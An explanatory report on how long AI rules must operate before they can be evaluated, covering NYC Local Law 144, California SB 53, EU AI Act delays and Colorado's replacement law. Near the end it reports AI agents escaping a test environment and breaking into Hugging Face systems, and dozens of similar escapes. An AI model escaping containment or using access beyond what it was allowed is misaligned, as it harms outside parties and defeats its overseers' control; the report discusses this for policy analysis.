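# How long an AI rule must operate before anyone can judge whether it works

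## What AI rules require and what it means for a rule to work

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by placing duties on the companies that build it and the organisations that use it. These duties are typically procedural, requiring a company to publish certain facts, let an outsider examine its software, or write down the dangers it foresees and what it does about them. Legislators hope these procedures will lead to results such as fairer hiring or fewer accidents, and people who ask whether an AI rule "works" usually mean whether it produces those results.

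Most of these laws are young. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires audits of hiring software, in July 2023, and California's law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026. Nobody could know beforehand what either would do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes all laws as experiments to some extent, because legislators are often unsure how a regulation will affect people and businesses. But in 2021 only a third of its members systematically required evaluations of laws already in operation, about the same share as in 2014.

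### Three kinds of duty

A disclosure rule obliges a company or agency to publish or report information. California has one for training data, the material an AI model learns from. According to the legislative digest that CalMatters carries, a developer that offers Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or similar content) must post documentation on its website about the data used to train it. The developer complies with the rule by posting this documentation.

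An audit rule requires someone to have a system examined, usually by an outsider, against stated criteria. New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or screens candidates. It bars an employer from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out these terms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers.

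The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

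A risk-management rule requires an organisation to identify, document and reduce risks using its own procedures. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, contains one. Large developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, must publish an up-to-date framework explaining how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must also implement the framework, but they largely choose the procedures themselves.

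A single statute often contains more than one kind of duty. SB 53 also requires transparency reports and has the state set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Evaluators therefore do better to judge each duty separately than to judge the whole statute at once.

The kind of duty also affects when anyone can check compliance. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage of an algorithm's life that a rule targets from the stage at which somebody assesses compliance. Either can fall before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. California's training-data duty concerns choices developers make before training, but the public can read about them only when the system reaches the market. New York's auditors normally work from data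 on a tool's past use, so their evidence starts to build up once the tool is sorting real applicants.

### From a law to a result

A law must go through several steps before it can make hiring decisions fairer. The legislature passes it, its duties begin to bind on the application date, an agency enforces them, companies comply, companies change their practice, and outcomes change. Evaluators call a written account of these steps and the assumptions behind them a theory of change. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, suggests that evaluators also explore all the reasons why the steps might not happen, of which there are many for Local Law 144.

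The city enacted the law in December 2021, almost 22 months after it was proposed, according to the dates in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. DCWP then worked on the detailed rules until April 2023. A law can lose much of its reach during this period. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP did not start enforcing it until six months later, on 5 July.

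Enforcement was weak after that too. It depends on complaints, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer broke the law by sending no notice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

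Enforcement can also get stronger over time. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a DCWP with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to take stock of their automated hiring tools. Employers may thus face much stronger enforcement in the law's fourth year than in its first, even though their duty is the same. A study of the early years measures the law as DCWP enforced it then, and its findings may not apply to later years.

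Compliance can also fail because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or the law does not apply to it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since an audit that reveals a gap between groups could help someone sue them under other laws.

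An employer that publishes its audit may still change nothing about its practice, because Local Law 144 does not require any particular action in response to the results. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men satisfies this law by posting the number, although it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The audit may also miss where bias enters. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's regulations do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or all or part of the decision process around it. An audit of the tool alone could find a good impact ratio even if the recruiters who read its scores favour one group.

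The last step depends on job seekers. The law's designers expected applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would pressure employers and software vendors to improve them. For this to happen, applicants must find the audit, understand it and have somewhere else to apply. Wright and colleagues found that poor accessibility and usability limited how much the law helped ordinary job seekers. They also point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human recruiters, so even with better web pages, an applicant who avoids the software cannot know whether the alternative is fairer.

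How to fix a rule depends on which link breaks. If few employers publish audits and discrimination stays the same, the result is little evidence about whether published audits reduce discrimination, because so few were published. The rule then needs better enforcement or a clearer scope. If nearly all employers publish and discrimination stays the same, there is reason to doubt that published audits reduce it, and to consider a different kind of rule.

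### Outputs, outcomes and comparisons

An output is what a rule directly produces, such as a published audit or a filed report. An outcome is the change in the world the rule is meant to bring about. Outputs are much easier to count. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits under Local Law 144 that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These audits are outputs of the law, but they are poor evidence on discrimination because many lacked demographic data for some applicants, combined data in opaque ways or used test data instead of real applications. The researchers found that, depending on what the missing demographic data contained, the tools could often fall below the 0.8 threshold.

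The same distinction separates monitoring from evaluation. In the UK government's guidance, monitoring means collecting data to see whether officials did what they said they would do and how the measures of success are changing. Evaluation means finding out whether the policy caused those changes, for whom and why. DCWP could monitor Local Law 144 by counting audits, complaints and fines each quarter, and do so for ten years without learning whether the law had made hiring fairer.

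To learn that, an evaluator must compare the measured result with a baseline and a counterfactual. The baseline is the level of the measure recorded before the rule could have affected it. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that women's average impact ratio at covered employers was 0.78 in the year before the law and 0.86 two years after it. The change from the baseline is 0.86 − 0.78 = 0.08. Suppose also that vendors were improving their software anyway, and that the ratio would have reached 0.84 without the law. The effect of the law is then 0.86 − 0.84 = 0.02, a quarter of the apparent gain.

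The baseline depends on records from before the rule, and for Local Law 144 there are few. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial tools, so there are no earlier mandatory audits to compare with. The counterfactual is harder to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened in New York without the law. Evaluators must estimate it, usually from people or periods that the rule did not affect.

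A simple before-and-after study is sometimes enough, but the UK guidance reserves it for a local policy with a single purpose, a stable setting, results within one to three years, and few or no other explanations for a change. New York's law is local, but its setting is hardly stable because vendors keep changing the software, and employers have other reasons to want fair tools, including the older discrimination laws.

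### Four questions in one

A rule can "work" in at least four senses: companies obey it, they change what they do, harm falls, or the benefit justifies the burden. A rule can work in some of these senses and not in others. For example, an employer might drop its screening software to avoid the audit requirement. It would publish no audit results and its hiring practice would have changed completely, but the effect on discrimination would depend on how fair its human recruiters are.

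Evidence on compliance is available earliest, because an evaluator can look for the required documents as soon as they are due. Wright and colleagues reported on Local Law 144 only five months into its enforcement. At that point, they could learn which employers had posted audits and notices, and how hard these were to find.

A change in practice takes longer to see, because the evaluator has to observe the same organisation at least twice. If an employer with a yearly audit duty published its first audit in July 2023, the evaluator would normally have no second audit to compare it with until the summer of 2024. Two audits might show that the tool's results had shifted, but not why. The evaluator would need interviews or internal records to find out whether the employer had adjusted the tool, given it less weight or bought another one.

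How long it takes to see a fall in harm depends mostly on how often the harm occurs. Hiring software screens many applicants, so with good data a change in selection rates could show up within a few rounds of hiring. The catastrophic accidents that SB 53 is meant to prevent are rare, and most people would expect several years without one even if California had not passed the law.

The question of cost has to be answered after the others, because a study of value for money generally relies on an estimate of the rule's impact. An early study would also be skewed, because an employer pays for an audit before it may use the tool, while any benefit to applicants comes afterwards. A study in the first year would count most of the set-up costs and very little of the benefit, so almost any rule would look like poor value.

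### Which aim to test

A rule may have several aims and achieve only some of them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues attribute wider purposes to it, including informed choices for job seekers and a market for algorithm audits. They report that the law created business for auditors and made some information about hiring tools public, but did little to help ordinary applicants choose. They concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

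Groves and colleagues were harsher, and judged that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They conducted their interviews between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement, and focused mainly on auditors' work. The interviews are good evidence that the law's definitions were unclear and that auditors struggled to get data, but they cannot establish what happened to applicants.

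SB 53 has even more varied aims. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) records that the governor presented it as a law that "builds public trust". A survey could test that within months. The duty to report safety incidents gives state officials information, and it works if they learn of events they would otherwise have missed. The law is also meant to deter dangerous conduct, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The examples of violations in Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* are all failures to publish or report, so much of the deterrence works indirectly, by making companies more careful about risks they have to describe in public.

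The same number can even be a good sign for one of these aims and a bad sign for another. If companies reported twice as many incidents in the law's second year as in its first, state officials who wanted information would have reason to be pleased, but anyone who treated the reports as a count of accidents would conclude that AI had become more dangerous under the law.

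## Fixing the date from which a rule can be judged

Any claim about a law's first or second year depends on when the count begins, and a law has at least six plausible start dates: when it is proposed, when the legislature passes it, when its duties begin to apply, when any grace period that some companies may have ends, when officials or standards bodies publish detailed compliance guidance (often late), and when an agency brings its first case. These dates can be years apart. At the end of 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 was two years old counting from its passage, one year from the day it took effect, and six months from the start of enforcement.

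The best starting date depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. For compliance, it is clearly the date the rule begins to apply, because nobody can violate a duty before then. An evaluator who counts from passage will treat the preparation period as time in which the rule achieved nothing. For changes in practice, the application date may be too late, since companies can start preparing as soon as they expect the rule. A study of deterrence should also look at the first enforcement case, when companies learn the penalty for a violation. If companies cannot tell what a duty requires until a technical standard appears, a study that begins earlier may mostly measure their confusion.

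### Companies that move early or late

An anticipation effect, a change in behaviour before a rule applies because people expect it, distorts the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of companies tested their software for bias in the year before a government proposed a testing rule, 50% in the last year before the rule applied, and 60% a year afterwards. The gain is 10 percentage points if the baseline is the last year before the rule applied, and 40 points if it is the year before the proposal. The 40-point figure may be too high, because a longer period leaves more room for other causes, such as cheaper testing software. But the 10-point figure leaves out every company that acted early because of the rule.

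Anticipation can also make things worse for a while. A company that expects a strict rule may rush a product to market before the rule applies, especially if the law exempts products already on sale. The months before the rule applies then look unusually bad and the months after look unusually good, even if the rule changed only the timing of launches. Companies that instead expect a postponement have a reason to stop preparing.

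A longer gap between passage and application leaves more room for such effects. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it applied. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, became law in 2016 and applied from 2018. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and some of its duties will not apply until four years later.

Late compliance also distorts the comparison, by making the rule's effect smaller at first. Suppose a rule lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points at any company that complies, and the share of companies complying rises steadily from zero on the application date to 80% a year later. The average share over that year is 40%, so the average effect across all companies is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If compliance stays at 80%, the effect in the second year is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. A study of the first year alone would find half the second-year effect.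 Monthly figures would at least show that the effect was still growing.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, requires transparency about others, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. These rules do not all apply from the same date. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, dates the first eight prohibitions, which include bans on social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, to February 2025. Under Article 113 of the Act, duties on providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those providers until a year later. An evaluator of these duties could therefore start counting from either date.

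The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were also due. The EU postponed them six days beforehand, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date depends on the type of system:

- For the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, the duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
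- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which the Act lists in Annex I, they moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Commentators date the amending regulation differently. For example, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places its adoption in June 2026, when Parliament voted. According to the regulation's text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July, the date in its title. The EU published it on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July. An evaluator needs the 27 July date, because the old timetable remained the law until then. Raposo also describes the first postponement as seventeen months, but the period from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen.

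Companies knew well before July that a delay was likely. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed the change on 19 November 2025. A survey of companies in spring 2026 would make a poor baseline, because it could have included some that had prepared for the old date and others that had stopped preparing when they heard about the proposal. A survey from before November 2025 would also have a problem, because companies had by then known about the original duties for more than a year.

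The EU's legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise the law. They argued that keeping the August date risked a significant rise in companies' costs. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, wrote that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time".

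Because of the delay, there cannot be a full year of experience with the duties on hiring and credit systems to evaluate before December 2028, more than four years after the Act entered into force. Even then, many systems may fall outside the duties, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the application date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation clarifies that if a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model before that date, it can keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

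This exemption can hide the rule's effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 hiring tools are on sale in December 2028 and the rule covers only the 100 that are new or significantly redesigned. If the rule reduces faults by 20% in those tools, and all the tools started with the same fault rate, faults across the market fall by only 0.1 × 20% = 2%. An evaluator who looked at the whole market could easily miss this, so it is better to record when each system first went on sale and when its design last changed significantly. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027, so a burst of launches that autumn would suggest that they were anticipating the rule.

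Some duties have changed after they began to apply. From February 2025 the Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The amending regulation softened this duty in July 2026, and companies must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. A study comparing staff training in early 2025 with training in 2027 would cover two different duties, so it would need to treat 27 July 2026 as a second start date.

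Two further changes took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act began to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, the ninth entry on a list that its review clause requires the Commission to re-examine. A grace period for marking AI output also ended. Providers of generative AI have had to mark their systems' output as artificial since 2 August 2026, but those with systems already on the market had another four months. Anyone who tested popular image generators in September 2026 would have found some whose output was lawfully unmarked, and could have mistaken this for a violation.

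### The missing technical standards

The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use these standards, but they have a strong incentive to do so. Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, each company must work out for itself what, say, adequate risk management involves.

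The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned of "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision renewed the request for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. Slides from the standards committee, which EU officials circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026. The later date fits better with the decision's expiry in February 2027, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines.

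To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let drafts skip the final vote if the consultation on them went well, an exceptional measure they describe in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version of the standard, on which work would begin immediately after publication. This may get companies a usable text sooner, but early compliers could end up following one version and later compliers another.

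The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which it did on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the end of October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. The same committee had published other documents, including one on the skills of AI ethicists listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, but these do not give companies a presumption of conformity.

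Companies were also waiting to learn which systems count as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on that question were still a draft in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Other guidance will come close to the new application date. For instance, the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, to publish a template for the plans providers must make to monitor their systems after sale.

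An evaluator should keep a separate record of when each standard and guideline became available. If the standard on risk management arrives in mid-2028, poor risk management in early 2028 could mean that the duty does not work or that companies did not yet know how to fulfil it. Comparing compliance before and after the standard appears would help separate these explanations. Not every study should start from the date of the last standard, because the duties bind companies even without standards and some companies will comply without them.

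### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's legislature repealed an AI law before it was due to apply. Senate Bill 24-205, from May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules. It covered AI tools that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. It would have required businesses to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of their high-risk tools each year, maintain a risk-management programme and notify the state's attorney general of known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

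Almost immediately after Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to revisit it (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Legislators failed to agree on a revision in 2025 but postponed the application date from February to 30 June 2026. The governor then convened a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026.

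Elon Musk's company xAI added to the pressure by suing in April 2026 to block enforcement of the 2024 law. On 27 April a federal court approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general to delay enforcement of that law and of any replacement passed in the 2026 legislative session, according to Complete Colorado (2026).

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and gave it final approval on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists 14 May as the act's effective date, but companies' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027. An evaluator who counted from the listed effective date would start more than seven months too early.

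The new law repealed the 2024 provisions less than seven weeks before they were due to apply. Nobody was ever legally required to follow the risk-management duties in them, so Colorado provides no evidence that such duties protect people or that they fail to.

There may be evidence that businesses prepared for the law in advance. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks many had probably adopted procedures for the June date and would now have to decide whether to keep them, though this is an expectation rather than a count. A survey could test it and ask whether the procedures had changed any decisions. But companies that prepared early for a law in such obvious trouble were probably more cautious than average, so their experience would be a poor guide to how the duties would have affected other companies.

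Supporters of repeal objected mainly to the 2024 law's cost and lack of clarity. Industry groups and some policymakers called it too complex and impractical to implement, according to PYMNTS (2026). CFO Dive (2026) reported that state officials worried about innovation and competition, and that xAI argued the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Federal officials objected more broadly that differing state laws could weaken the United States in competition over AI. Even Rodriguez came to describe his law as "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

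The argument against repeal was that people would lose protection. The new law does not impose a duty of care or require impact assessments or a risk-management programme, and it leaves discrimination to older laws. Companies no longer have to explain how their systems work, and the liability provisions are weaker, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Rodriguez said of the remaining protections, "It's not as much as I would have liked."

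The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the record of a Senate committee hearing, lists no witness against the replacement. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favour, while Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce were among those who wanted amendments. The lack of opposition does not show that the 2024 duties were a mistake, because the duties had never been in force and both sides were arguing from predictions. Some supporters may also have preferred a weaker law to another delay.

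The replacement is mainly a disclosure rule. Companies must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language, and the person can ask for corrections to their data and for a human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to clarify several of these duties by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, so companies may not receive the final details until then.

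Companies in Colorado may comply late. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. Shook, Hardy & Bacon read this as applying only to civil penalties, so the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. But a company that received a notice on the law's first day could normally avoid a penalty by complying at the beginning of March, and one that received no notice might wait longer. The start date could also change. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

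### How old the main rules are

The table below shows each rule's age, counted from its application date to 5 December 2026. It lists the parts of the AI Act separately because a single age for the whole Act would be misleading. By then, the oldest rule had applied for less than four years, California's SB 53 had applied for less than one, and the AI Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply.

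| Rule | Application date | Time applied by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring software) | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 | 3 years 11 months; 3 years 5 months with enforcement |
| EU AI Act: first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act: AI literacy | 2 February 2025; softer duty from 27 July 2026 | 1 year 10 months; 4 months in its softer form |
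| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
| California's training-data disclosure law | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
| EU AI Act: marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 4 months; 3 days for older systems |
| EU AI Act: ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 3 days |
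| Colorado SB 24-205 (high-risk AI) | None; repealed in May 2026 | Never applied |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | 1 January 2027 | Not yet applied |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Not yet applied |
| EU AI Act: high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Not yet applied |

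## Choosing what to measure and recording it before the rule applies

Evidence on compliance arrives long before evidence on harm, so an evaluator needs at least one measure for each step between a rule and its intended result, and an estimate of the earliest date each measure could change.

The table lists candidate measures for each kind of rule. Most will not change detectably until after the earliest date.

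| Kind of rule | Link | Measure | Earliest date it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Compliance | Share of covered companies that have published the document; a score for how much it contains | Application date, or sooner if companies act early |
| Disclosure | Practice | Changes in what the documents describe, such as the sources of training data | Second version of the document, or the company's next product |
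| Disclosure | Outcome | Complaints and appeals from people who received a notice | Weeks after the first notices |
| Audit | Compliance | Audits completed and published | Deadline for the first audit |
| Audit | Practice | Defects found, and the share of them fixed | First audit for defects found; second audit of the same system for defects fixed |
| Audit | Outcome | Measured disparities between groups in real decisions | First full round of decisions after a fix |
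| Risk-management | Compliance | Frameworks and risk reports filed | Application date |
| Risk-management | Practice | Days between finding a fault and fixing it | Once companies have found and fixed a first batch of faults |
| Risk-management | Outcome | Serious incidents per unit of use | First period in which people use systems built under the rule |

In September 2026, when California's SB 53 had applied for less than nine months, a watchdog group called the Midas Project checked whether OpenAI had published the risk assessments it had committed to publish. The group said OpenAI had not, and so may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

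Some measures can rise for good reasons or bad ones. A company that starts looking for defects will usually find more, so a high count in the first year may mean only that the search is working. The share of defects fixed is easier to interpret. Complaints are also ambiguous, because people can complain only about decisions they know of. When Colorado's new law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, complaints may rise just because of the notices.

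Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, are a weak outcome measure, although they are cheap and easy to repeat. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains why. A benchmark tests fixed outputs and cannot capture how people use a system or how it changes after release. A model may also have seen the questions in training, and the best models eventually score too close to 100% for the test to separate them. Records of real decisions are harder to obtain but closer to the rule's purpose.

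### How a reporting duty inflates the count

Incident counts are especially easy to misread because a duty to report incidents changes how many are recorded, which is called the reporting effect. Without such a duty, a company may fail to notice or record a problem its system has caused, and it has little reason to tell anyone about the problems it does record. Once the duty applies, the company has to monitor its systems, train staff to recognise incidents and send in reports, so a larger share of incidents is recorded.

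The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that someone records. In this invented example, the rule works well:

| | Year before the rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | 48 |

True incidents fall by a quarter in the first year, but recorded incidents triple, because the share recorded has quadrupled and 4 × 0.75 = 3. A newspaper that had only the bottom row would report that the rule had failed. In the second year the share recorded stays the same, so recorded and true incidents both fall by 20%. An evaluator who relies on official counts may therefore have to wait until reporting levels off before starting the comparison, which would then miss the first year's improvement.

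The number of reports can also fall without any gain in safety, because companies may report less if they learn that reports lead to fines or lawsuits.

In 2025 California officials reported that the state used no high-risk AI systems, and in 2026 they reported six, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The state had failed to report some of those six the year before, so the increase is a poor measure of how fast its use of such systems grew. Laws that make companies disclose data breaches raise the same difficulty.

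One way to reduce the problem is to count only severe incidents, which are hard to hide even without a duty to report them. Suppose 20 of the 200 incidents before the rule were severe and 90% of these came to light, giving 18 on record. In the rule's first year, 15 are severe and 95% come to light, giving about 14. The severe count falls even though the total count triples. But this leaves fewer cases to compare, and a difference between 18 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

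Another way is to compare the official reports with a list from outside sources, such as victims, journalists, court filings and security researchers. Suppose that companies report 60 incidents in the first year, outsiders list 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Companies reported 20 of the 50 incidents that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If that share holds for all incidents, the true number is 60 / 0.4 = 150. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful here because big incidents tend to appear on both. This makes the estimated total too low.

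Incidents can also rise because people use AI more, and dividing by use corrects for this. Ho and colleagues note that US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the number in 2023. If each use had stayed equally risky, incidents at those agencies would also have more than doubled. An evaluator could count incidents per million users, or per thousand hours of work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Companies hold most of these usage figures, so a reporting rule should ideally require companies to submit them along with the incidents.

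### What California's reporting duty has delivered

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public-records law and does not require Cal OES to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use the reports as a measure.

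A case from July 2026 gives an idea of what the duty misses. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

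The reason lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains them in LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. Three require physical harm to have occurred already:

- The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
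- A loss of control over a model has to meet the same condition.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can judge this with confidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also concludes that the break-in triggered no mandatory report. It describes the definition as limited to behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face agents were taking part in one.

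This narrowness was deliberate. Legislators had cut some categories back to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier proposed a broader one, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

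Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who defend the law, judge it by a different aim. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, call the law a critical first step and agree that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

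Even by that standard, the incident duty did not work in the Hugging Face case, because officials got their evidence from a company's voluntary disclosure. Cal OES may have learned more through a separate reporting requirement. According to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make.

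The state reacted quickly once the facts were public. On 18 September the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asking officials to consider a wider definition to cover the recent incidents. Two months later officials recommended expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). That announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

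LawAI recommends that developers report specific events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. It also recommends reporting near misses and extending the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. The duty now covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the main model in the break-in passed that threshold.

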